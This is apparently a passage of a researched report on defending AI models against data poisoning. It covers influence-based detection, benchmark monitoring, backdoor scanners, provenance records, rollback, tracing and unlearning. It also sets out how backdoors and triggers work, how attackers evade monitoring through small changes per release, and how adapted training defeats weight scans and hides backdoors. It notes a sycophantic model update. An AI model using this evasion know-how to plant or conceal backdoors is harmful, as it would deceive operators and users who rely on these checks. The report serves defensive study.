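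Results were weaker for opinions planted in a chatbot. *f-INE* (2025) ranked training records by their influence on test questions about Joe Biden. The top 20% of records contained more than 60% of the biased instructions about him, compared with 44% for an earlier method and the 20% expected from random choice. A defender who doesn't know the subject of an attack has to guess which questions to use, and a poisoned record about an obscure company may have almost no influence on any of them.

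Operators can also use influence to check documents fetched at answer time. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) describes TRACE, a method that looks for the words that most affect the answer. With balanced settings, its detection rate stayed above 80% and exceeded 90% with the model Phi-4-mini. With that model, it also wrongly flagged just over 10% of clean cases, which would be a lot of false alarms for a busy search tool.

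### Honest records that look like poison

A record's self-influence is its effect on the model's answer to that same record. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains that clean examples usually have low self-influence because similar examples support the same answer, so removing one changes little. The paper ranked images of handwritten digits by self-influence and found that 16 of the top 20 had wrong labels or were ambiguous, while the other four were sound.

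A genuine record with little support can get as high a suspicion score as an error. The first report of a drug's side effect has no similar records to support it. A report that a company has replaced its chief executive contradicts years of older text, much as a planted falsehood would. A rule that requires records to agree will tend to remove minority opinions, even sincere ones.

An overall false-positive rate can hide this bias. Suppose 1% of clean records are in a minority dialect, and a filter wrongly flags half of those but only 0.5% of the rest. Its overall false-positive rate is

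0.01 × 50% + 0.99 × 0.5% ≈ 1%,

the same as in the earlier example. Discarding the flagged records would remove just 1% of the clean data but half of everything written in the dialect. The next model would then have fewer such records to learn from, and a filter built on that model might find the dialect even more unusual.

Operators can measure false positives separately for different languages, subjects and groups of users. They can also hold new claims for a few days instead of deleting them, and admit them once better evidence appears. This works well for news that other sources will soon report, such as a change of chief executive, but less well for minority opinions, which may never gain wider support.

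### Why average scores miss a targeted change

After training, an operator can compare the new model with the previous checkpoint. This can reveal the effects of missing records as well as planted ones, and it discards no training data. But the operator can miss a change in the model's behavior if the tests don't include inputs that trigger it.

A model's average benchmark score is almost no help in detecting poison that affects only a few questions. Suppose ten of a benchmark's 10,000 questions concern one company, and poison makes a model that scored 80% get all ten wrong. If nothing else changes, its score falls by at most 0.1 percentage points, which is less than the standard error of about 0.4 points. If the attack needs a trigger that no test question contains, the score may not change at all.

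*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared about 800 backdoored models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, to models fine-tuned on clean data. The backdoored models' average accuracy across four benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and truthfulness stayed within about 2.5% of the clean models' average, but scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, moved by as much as 10%. Backdoors that switched off refusals lowered this score, while those that planted negative opinions raised it, so an operator who watched only for falling scores would have missed the second kind.

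Hughes and colleagues suggest monitoring TruthfulQA scores for signs of tampering. This is useful if the operator has a clean model for comparison, as they did, but they also call access to such a model unrealistic for a defender. In a retraining loop, the previous checkpoint is a reasonable substitute, but ordinary training also changes scores, and that checkpoint may itself be poisoned.

Fixed questions on sensitive subjects give a clearer signal. An operator could prepare 500 requests for code in which a security mistake would be serious, then count the answers that changed between checkpoints. If 30 changed from safe to unsafe and five from unsafe to safe, the net change would be only 5% of the set. But if both directions were equally likely, 30 or more of the 35 changes would be toward unsafe code only about once in 90,000 comparisons. Statistical analysis can't reveal a problem that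 none of the questions test for, as OpenAI found with its sycophantic update.

The number of questions also matters. If a behaviour appears in a fraction p of relevant answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent answers is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a behaviour appears in 1% of a model's answers, checking 299 answers gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If a backdoor never appears without its trigger, asking more questions that lack the trigger won't reveal it.

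An attacker can also avoid an alarm by keeping the change in each release small. Suppose the operator investigates any change of more than two points from the previous checkpoint. A shift of one point per release would never set off the alarm but would add up to ten points after ten releases. Also comparing each release with an older, trusted checkpoint would catch this. But the older model's answers gradually go out of date, so legitimate new facts would also set off alarms, and someone would have to review the expected answers.

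Open-ended audits use broader questions, and Draganov and colleagues tried several on their models. They asked one group of models directly about their preferences and had another language model judge whether something was "off" about the answers. The judge flagged every model with an ordinary planted preference, but it also flagged a clean model in 30% of tests. If one model in 100 were poisoned, only about 3% of these flags would be correct. Direct questions worked much less well when the preference appeared only with a trigger. Petri, an automated auditor that holds longer conversations with a model, barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones for either kind of preference.

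### Scanning for backdoors

A backdoor scanner tries to find the trigger, so that the operator doesn't have to wait for an attacker to use it. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner developed at Microsoft that works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and generates text with 510 different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned training examples in response, sometimes including the trigger.
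2. It looks for strings that appear repeatedly in this text.
3. It places each candidate string before a few ordinary prompts, measures the model's reaction and keeps the ten most suspicious candidates.
4. It tries those ten on more prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

The third step gives each candidate x the score

L(x) = average over prompts of [γ·L_attn + δ·L_ent + ζ·L_div],

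where γ, δ and ζ are weights and a low score is suspicious. L_attn is low when the model largely ignores the trigger while processing the rest of the prompt. L_ent is low when the output becomes predictable, as it does if the model always replies with the same phrase. L_div is low when the model's usual answer becomes unlikely.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed phrase, and 5 of 6 that made it write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is too few to establish a low false-positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of clearing all 13.

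When the scanner missed a fixed-phrase backdoor, either the second step had failed to pick out the trigger from the generated text or the third had ranked it too low. The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of it often sets off the backdoor. In one small model, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. An attacker might be able to remove this advantage by training a backdoor that responds only to the full trigger.

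Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner needs access to the model's weights and works best when the trigger always produces the same output. A company can access the weights of its own retrained models, though its customers usually can't. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

Tests on other kinds of backdoor recovered less evidence of the poisoned data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose trigger was a user's obsessive interest in a fictional series, such as Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated freely was related to the backdoor. This was not a test of the full scanner, because the researchers used one setting instead of 510 and stopped each text after 30 tokens. But it suggests that some models rarely reveal their poisoned examples,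 and the scanner's later steps can't find a trigger that never appears in the first step's output.

Hughes and colleagues tested a simpler search on ToxScreen. They made a list of about 24,000 random tokens plus the real trigger, and placed each in about 150 prompts to see which most often produced the unwanted behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Three methods that used gradients to build a trigger from scratch never found the real one.

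Even the result of 14 out of 28 is inflated, because the researchers had put the trigger on the list of candidates. A defender could list every token in a model's vocabulary, but not every phrase or style of writing. In one model, 97% of the random candidates also caused the unwanted behaviour, so ranking the trigger first meant little. Other models had become easy to jailbreak, meaning that many inputs could make them ignore their safety training. Hughes and colleagues note that this weakness is a warning sign even if nobody finds the trigger.

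*Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, by Hughes, Xing and colleagues, argues that a defender has to know which behaviour to look for. A model that answers in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:" has also learned a conditional behaviour, but a harmless one, so a search for every conditional behaviour would produce many false positives.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their scanner requires no knowledge of the target behaviour. That is true of its first three steps, but the last step used a separate test for each kind of attack, one for repeated phrases and one for insecure code. Someone would have to devise another test for a backdoor that subtly favours one company. In practice, therefore, defenders do seem to need some idea of the behaviour, although a scanner can narrow the search without it.

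Another approach is to inspect the weights without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, identified a token from the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors planted in two small models. The scan failed in all 16 cases where the attacker had adapted the training to defeat it, and the backdoors still worked. That adaptation required control of the training run, which someone who only submits records doesn't have, so the scan may be more useful to an operator worried about poisoned records from its users than to someone downloading a model from a stranger.

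Hiding a backdoor can also weaken it. Hughes and colleagues trained some models to behave internally like clean ones whenever the trigger was absent. Backdoors that switched off refusals worked 9% of the time on average after this training, compared with 39% without it. Backdoors that planted negative opinions still worked about 68% of the time, excluding one model that the training badly damaged.

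### Staged release

In a staged release, the operator gives the new model to a small share of users first and watches for complaints, unusual outputs or changes in how people use it. This can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, and it limits how many people a bad model reaches.

A small trial is less likely to reveal rare behaviour. If a model receives a million requests a day and gives a harmful answer to one in 100,000, a full release would produce ten harmful answers a day. A trial with 1% of the traffic would produce about one every ten days, and a user would still have to notice and report it. Users quickly notice flattery, but they may accept insecure code that runs correctly. An attacker's trigger may also never appear during the trial.

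Staged release discards no training data, but it delays good updates as well as bad ones. On a five-hour cycle like Cursor's, a one-day trial would span almost five rounds of training. The operator would have to retrain less often or train newer versions on feedback from a model that had not yet passed its trial.

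## What can provenance records prove, and how do they help repair a poisoned model?

Provenance is a verifiable record of where data came from and what was done to it. It can prove that the data has not changed since it was recorded and show which key signed it, but it can't prove that the data was true or submitted in good faith. It is more useful after an attack, when the operator has to find out who sent the bad data, which checkpoints were trained on it, and how far back to roll the model.

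### Hashes, signatures, logs and manifests

A cryptographic hash is a short value computed from data in such a way that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 32-byte hash for any file, and changing one letter of the file gives a completely different hash. If a file's hash matches one recorded earlier, its bytes have not changed. The recorded hash has to be kept somewhere the attacker can't reach, or the attacker can replace the file and the hash together.

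A digital signature solves that problem. The signer combines the hash with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the result. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key approved those exact bytes. It doesn't show that the signer read them, or that nobody had stolen the key.

An append-only log also protects the order of entries. Each entry's hash covers the previous hash as well as the new record:

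hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ).

Changing or deleting an old record therefore changes every later hash. The log's operator could still recalculate the chain from that point on, so someone else has to keep a copy of a recent hash. The operator could arrange this by publishing a hash every day.

A signed dataset manifest is a signed list of the hashes of all the records in a dataset. For a million records, the hashes take up 32 megabytes. The manifest reveals any record that someone adds or deletes after the signing, so it can detect poisoning by deletion, which content filters can't. It can't reveal records that an attacker removed before the signing.

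The table applies these tools to four attacks.

| Attack | Do the hash and signature checks pass? | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone alters a file between publication and download | No, if the publisher hashed or signed the original | The checks themselves |
| Someone resubmits a genuine, signed vote | Yes | A nonce or an idempotency key |
| The owner of a real account casts a malicious vote | Yes | Caps, or agreement among independent users |
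| A crawler hashes a web page after an attacker has poisoned it | Yes | Comparison with older copies or other sources |

Hashes were designed for the first case. The US National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (2025), issued jointly with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, tells publishers to attach a hash to every item and downloaders to discard any item that doesn't match. This also discards items with harmless changes, such as a photograph that a website has recompressed.

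The agencies acknowledge that pages crawled from the open web have no trusted original to hash. They suggest relying on consensus instead. For example, a developer could accept an image-caption pair only if it appears on many websites. An attacker would then need many sites, which the Pravda network already has. A true report that only one local newspaper has published would also fail the test.

### A useful record for one training example

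The table shows what an operator could store with one piece of feedback on a coding assistant. The values are invented.

| Field | Example | Use after an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Feedback button, editor version 3.2 | Finds the route the attacker used |
| Time | 3 March, 14:05 | Narrows down which checkpoints are at risk |
| Account or device | Pseudonym 7F21 | Finds the sender's other records |
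| Model version | Checkpoint 412 wrote the answer | Finds other outputs from a bad checkpoint |
| Transformations | Names removed, text shortened | Shows whether the operator's own software caused the fault |
| Filter decisions | Passed duplicate check, version 9 | Shows which filter to repair |
| Training | Used in rounds 413 and 415 | Shows which checkpoints learned from the record |

The last field is not enough by itself. If round 414 started from checkpoint 413, then checkpoint 414 inherited the record's influence even though round 414 did not train on the record. The operator therefore also needs a log of each training round's starting checkpoint and data manifest.

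NSA and its partners recommend signing the original data and storing each lasting change as a new entry, signed by the person who made it. They also want the operator to check the database's certificate at the start of every training run. If the check fails, the operator should abort the run and audit the whole database.

Storage is unlikely to be the main obstacle. At 500 bytes per record, Tab's 400 million daily requests would produce 200 gigabytes of provenance data a day, and the operator could store less by keeping records only for the requests it trains on.

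The privacy risk is harder to avoid. A log that links every prompt and vote to an account records in detail what people asked and when, and a thief or an employee could misuse it. Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld note in *Hard to Forget* that strict interpretations of the legal right to erasure extend to models trained on a person's data. An append-only log makes erasure even harder, but operators may need to delete old material, according to the joint guidance.

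An operator can reduce this conflict by keeping the personal data in an ordinary database and only its hash in the log. But a plain hash doesn't hide short data such as a phone number, because someone could hash all ten billion ten-digit numbers and look for a match. Adding a long random secret to the data before hashing prevents this. Once the operator deletes both the data and the secret, nobody can work out what the remaining hash refers to.

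Deletion also limits later investigations. If the operator erases account identifiers after 30 days and someone discovers a backdoor after six months, nobody can tell which other records the attacker sent. Keeping the identifiers longer would help, but it would put every honest user's privacy at risk to prepare for a rare event.

### Guidance, standards and law

The joint guidance is voluntary, and the experiments described earlier suggest that two pieces of its advice are weak. It says slow changes in a model's performance are more likely to be natural drift and abrupt ones an attack, but Kravchik and colleagues poisoned industrial detectors through gradual changes that were meant to pass as normal. The guidance also suggests adding clean data to outnumber a small number of poisoned examples, but Souly and colleagues found that this does little against a backdoor with a rare trigger.

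Tools for signing finished models are further along than tools for recording what went into them. Google (2023) proposed using Sigstore, a system for signing software, to protect machine-learning models. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released a tool that signs models of any size or format (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, 2025). A user gives the tool the model, its signature and the supposed signer's identity, and the tool checks that they match (Sigstore, *Taming the Wild West of ML*). Signing matters because, as OpenSSF points out, the team that trains a large model is usually not the team that deploys it.

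Verifying a model's signature detects changes made after signing. If the training data was poisoned, the creators will unknowingly sign a backdoored model, and the signature will be valid. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes the check as confirming that a model is exactly what its creators intended, which is too broad because the check can't detect this kind of poisoning.

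Sharif makes a related criticism in an Internet-Draft (a proposal that anyone can submit to the IETF, not a standard), which says that signing a model with Sigstore leaves out where its training data came from. Some work is moving towards filling this gap. SciPy's *From Model to Trust* (2025), a conference talk summary, describes extending the signing method to datasets, and the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) discusses building towards tamper-proof records of a model's metadata.

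Content Credentials, which follow the C2PA standard, are signed records attached to a media file that describe its origin and edits. The joint guidance recommends them but warns that they do not show whether the content is true; for example, a signed photograph can have a false caption.

A machine-learning bill of materials lists the datasets, models and software behind a model. CycloneDX and SPDX are two formats for such lists. According to Sharif, they document a model's lineage but don't verify it cryptographically. A signature would show who made the claims in the list, but someone would still have to compare the list with the training data to check them.

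Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to include measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, but it does not prescribe signatures or logs. The EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems in July 2026. The National Law Review reported that month that they will now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system.

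There is little evidence of adoption. HiddenLayer, a security company that co-leads the OpenSSF project, says NVIDIA's NGC model catalogue is adopting the signing standard. HiddenLayer has an interest in the project's success, and its statement doesn't show how many users check the signatures. A brief search found no figures on this and no evidence that provenance records had reduced poisoning in practice.

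### Stopping the damage and choosing a checkpoint

When an operator finds a poisoned output, they should stop adding new data to training, because every further round may build on the bad one. They then have to find out whether the output came from the model's weights or from text in its context. *TracLLM* (2025) describes a way to find the text in a model's context that led to a wrong answer. If a retrieved web page is responsible, the operator can remove the page without changing the weights.

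If the weights are responsible, the operator has to go back to a checkpoint that was not trained on the poison. Suppose a coding assistant with a five-hour retraining cycle starts to write insecure code, and the operator discovers this after round 88, ten days after the first poisoned record entered training in round 41. Six tests are enough to find where the bad behaviour first appeared if the operator tests the checkpoint in the middle of the range and discards half the range each time.

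But the behaviour may not have appeared until round 60. In that case, checkpoints 41 to 59 pass the test but still contain some effect of the poison. More poison could then revive the backdoor, as in the two-stage attacks by Sanderson and colleagues. The safe choice is checkpoint 40, which the operator can identify only by knowing when the first poisoned record entered training.

Rolling the model back also loses what it learned from honest users after that point. If the operator trains on fixed examples or preference pairs, it can clean the data from the lost rounds and reuse it. If training requires on-policy data, the operator has to collect new data from users instead.

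### Tracing an output to the poisoned records

Lineage records narrow the search to certain training rounds, but each round may contain millions of training records, any of which could have influenced the output. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that starts from one misclassified input and searches for the training records responsible.

The method repeatedly splits the training data into two groups and discards a group that appears innocent. To form the groups, it calculates for each record x the gradient

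∇ℓ(F(x), null),

where F is the model and "null" is an output that gives every class the same probability. This gradient estimates how the weights of the final layer would change if the model forgot the record. Records with similar gradients go into the same group.

The software then makes a temporary copy of the model, F⁻, which it fine-tunes to forget one group while keeping what it learned from the rest. If x* is the misclassified input and y* the wrong answer, the group counts as innocent when

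ℓ(F⁻(x*), y*) ≤ ℓ(F(x*), y*).

This means the model is at least as confident in the wrong answer without the group, so the group was not needed to produce it. The software discards the innocent group, splits the remainder again, and stops when it can't discard any more. In the four backdoor tests that Shan and colleagues examined closely, this took at most four rounds.

They tested the method on six attacks against image and malware classifiers. In every test, at least 98.4% of the records it identified were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned records. A search took between 2 minutes and about 3.5 hours. Influence functions, the older method, scored below 69% on both measures in one of the easier tests and had not finished after 15 days on a larger dataset.

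The poisoned records the method missed may contribute little to the attack. In an attack that used eyeglasses as the trigger, the researchers removed only the missed records and retrained the model. The attack's success rate fell by 0.08%, compared with 1.02% when they removed the same number of poisoned records at random.

These are strong results, but the default backdoor attacks poisoned 10% of the training data. On CIFAR-10 that is 5,000 images, far more than a language model may need to learn a backdoor. At the reported accuracy, the method would also wrongly flag about 25 innocent images in that test, and Shan and colleagues stress that such errors could lead to false accusations. The method identifies only records, so they rely on provenance logs to find the supplier or breached server behind them.

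Later methods work on language models, with uneven results. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) traces unwanted outputs using the model's internal representations of text instead of gradients of its weights. In a set of 5,000 examples, 250 of them poisoned, it identified the poisoned ones with nearly 100% precision. Methods that used ordinary gradients did badly because the poisoned examples were so similar to the clean ones. A real training set would be much larger, and the trigger in this test was a fixed token at the start of the prompt.

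Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, reduced the size of the gradients by calculating them only for the model's last four blocks and compressing them. This let them process 939,343 training examples in about an hour on eight H100 processors. To test whether such gradients can link an output to the training examples that caused it, they used models that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure code. They ranked 6,000 insecure examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones by how similar their gradients were to those of the harmful outputs.

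In randomly chosen pairs of one insecure and one secure example, the insecure one ranked higher 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model and 60.4% for a Qwen model, compared with 50% by chance. The Qwen result is far too weak to justify blaming any particular record. Nobody had planted the data as an attack, so the test also provides little evidence about hidden triggers.

Both methods need the model's internal calculations. CodeTracer, from Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, needs only the training data and the reported output. It traces malicious code completions in three steps:

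1. A language model describes the unsafe logic of the completion in a structured form, leaving out superficial details such as variable names.
2. A search compares the malicious snippet with parts of every training file and selects the most similar files.
3. A language model decides whether each selected file contains the same unsafe logic.

Gao and colleagues tested CodeTracer on ten attacks and report consistently high accuracy. By default they hid 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones. This is a demanding test because, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, CodeTracer would flag 80 clean files, four times the number of poisoned ones.

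CodeTracer works only if the poisoned records contain the same unsafe logic as the output, so it would probably fail on a preference that the model learned from unrelated text. Gao and colleagues also assume that users report bad completions honestly. In a public service, an attacker could report a good answer as bad and get the operator to delete the honest records behind it.

In federated learning, the operator may have no access to the training records and so can trace only the participants. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) propose tracing the malicious participants after a misclassification. They found that existing training-time defences often helped little when participants' data differed widely or many participants were malicious.

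### When tracing misses some of the poison

Retraining without the identified records can fail if other poisoned records remain in the training data. In tests on image classifiers, *Corrective Machine Unlearning* found that removing 80% of the manipulated records and retraining from scratch was not enough to undo the damage, even when only 1% of the training data had been manipulated. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, explain that the undiscovered records reintroduce the trigger during retraining.

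In fine-tuning tests by Souly and colleagues, a few dozen poisoned examples could create a backdoor. If an attacker inserts 200 poisoned examples and the operator finds 160, the remaining 40 may be enough to create one.

Provenance records can help the operator find the 40 poisoned records that were missed. If the 160 records already found came from 12 accounts, the operator can remove everything those accounts sent, which would include the other 40 if the attacker sent them from the same accounts. This may also remove some honest data if the attacker had taken over other people's accounts. An attacker who uses each account only once can't be traced this way, but needs 200 accounts to send 200 records.

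The operator also has to deal with outputs of the affected checkpoints that have entered other training sets or agents' memories. One option is to remove only the outputs that show the unwanted behaviour, as OpenAI did with its goblins, but hidden preferences survived that kind of filtering in experiments by Draganov and colleagues. If each output is labelled with the model version that produced it, the operator can instead discard everything from the affected checkpoints. This is safer but wastes many good examples, and it doesn't remove copies that other people have published.

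### Why approximate unlearning is a poor substitute for retraining

Approximate unlearning adjusts a model's existing weights to avoid the computation that retraining requires. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight such methods under generous conditions, giving each a complete list of the poisoned records and up to 10% of the computing power used for the original training.

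None of them removed every kind of poison. The table shows one test, in which the attacker poisoned 2.5% of CIFAR-10 to make an image classifier worse overall.

| Treatment | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|
| None | 69.6% |
| Continue training on the clean data | 86.7% |
| SCRUB, which trains a student model to keep some of its teacher's knowledge and drop the rest | 84.2% |
| Continue training only the last layers on the clean data | 63.8% |
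| Reset the last layers and train them again | 43.3% |
| Reverse the training steps on the poisoned records | 10% |
| Retrain without the poison | 89.2% |

Continuing to train on clean data repaired most of this damage, while three treatments made the model worse. With ten classes, 10% accuracy is no better than guessing. But continued training typically failed against attacks that targeted particular images or used a trigger. The model's overall accuracy stayed competitive, so an operator who looked only at accuracy would have thought the repair had worked.

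The usual test of unlearning was also misleading. It looks at how well the model fits a record and tries to tell whether the record was in the training data. By this test, most methods appeared to have worked. Pawelczyk and colleagues devised a stricter one, in which they added random noise ξ to some training images and later calculated

I = ⟨g, ξ⟩ / (ε‖g‖),

where g shows how the model's loss changes as the original image changes and ε is the strength of the noise. If the model has no trace of the noise, I averages zero. After unlearning, it was still measurably above zero for most methods. An operator could plant such markers in advance to check whether a future repair removes them.

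Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations for the failures. Poisoned records seem to move the weights further than the same number of clean records, so undoing their effect takes more steps. They also seem to push the weights at right angles to the directions in which clean data pushes them, in which case more training on clean data would not bring the weights back. The researchers checked both explanations only in simple linear models, so the explanations are less certain than the failures.

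The tests used a small image classifier and GPT-2 with 355 million parameters. Newer methods may do better, but *Position* (2026), a paper on what unlearning means in language models, still cites the study as evidence that existing methods often leave the poisoned behaviour in place. Existing methods also degrade rapidly when the operator has identified less than 80% of the bad data, according to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026).

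One exception is Selective Synaptic Dampening, which weakens the weights most closely tied to the records to be forgotten. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, it removed a simple image backdoor when researchers had identified only 10% of the poisoned records. But when Pawelczyk and colleagues tested it alongside seven other methods, it did not reliably remove the poison.

Approximate unlearning is still useful for tracing, and Shan and colleagues used it that way. Their search needs only a rough estimate of whether a group of records contributed to an error, and it discards the altered copy of the model afterwards.

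### Running the training again

The reliable remedy is to retrain from a checkpoint saved before the poison entered the model. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) describes a way to do this exactly, by logging the original run in enough detail to repeat it. The log has 32 bytes for each small batch, plus an ordered list of record identifiers. The operator deletes the unwanted records, returns to an earlier checkpoint and repeats the same steps. In tests on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the results matched a run without those records bit for bit. The tests used a single graphics processor with fixed software. Exact repetition is harder for large models, which train on thousands of processors at once.

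The saving depends on where the bad records are. If k of them are scattered at random through a training run, the operator can keep on average only the first

1 / (k + 1)

of the run. For one record that is half, for nine it is a tenth, and for 250 it is 0.4%. Poison scattered through pre-training therefore means starting almost from the beginning. A retraining loop is easier to repair, because poison that arrived in the last ten days affects only the last ten days of training.

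*Revisiting the Past* (2025) presents a less resource-intensive alternative that estimates and undoes the influence of chosen records using checkpoints developers already save. The method needs no special logs, and the researchers applied it to existing OLMo models. Because it is approximate, an operator would have to test it against the actual attack before relying on it.

The operator should test any repaired model with the input that exposed the attack, variations on it, and any triggers found in the traced records. Comparing the model's answers with those of the last clean checkpoint would show whether the repair changed anything else. Before collecting new data, the operator also needs to close the route the poison came through, or the attacker can send the same records again.
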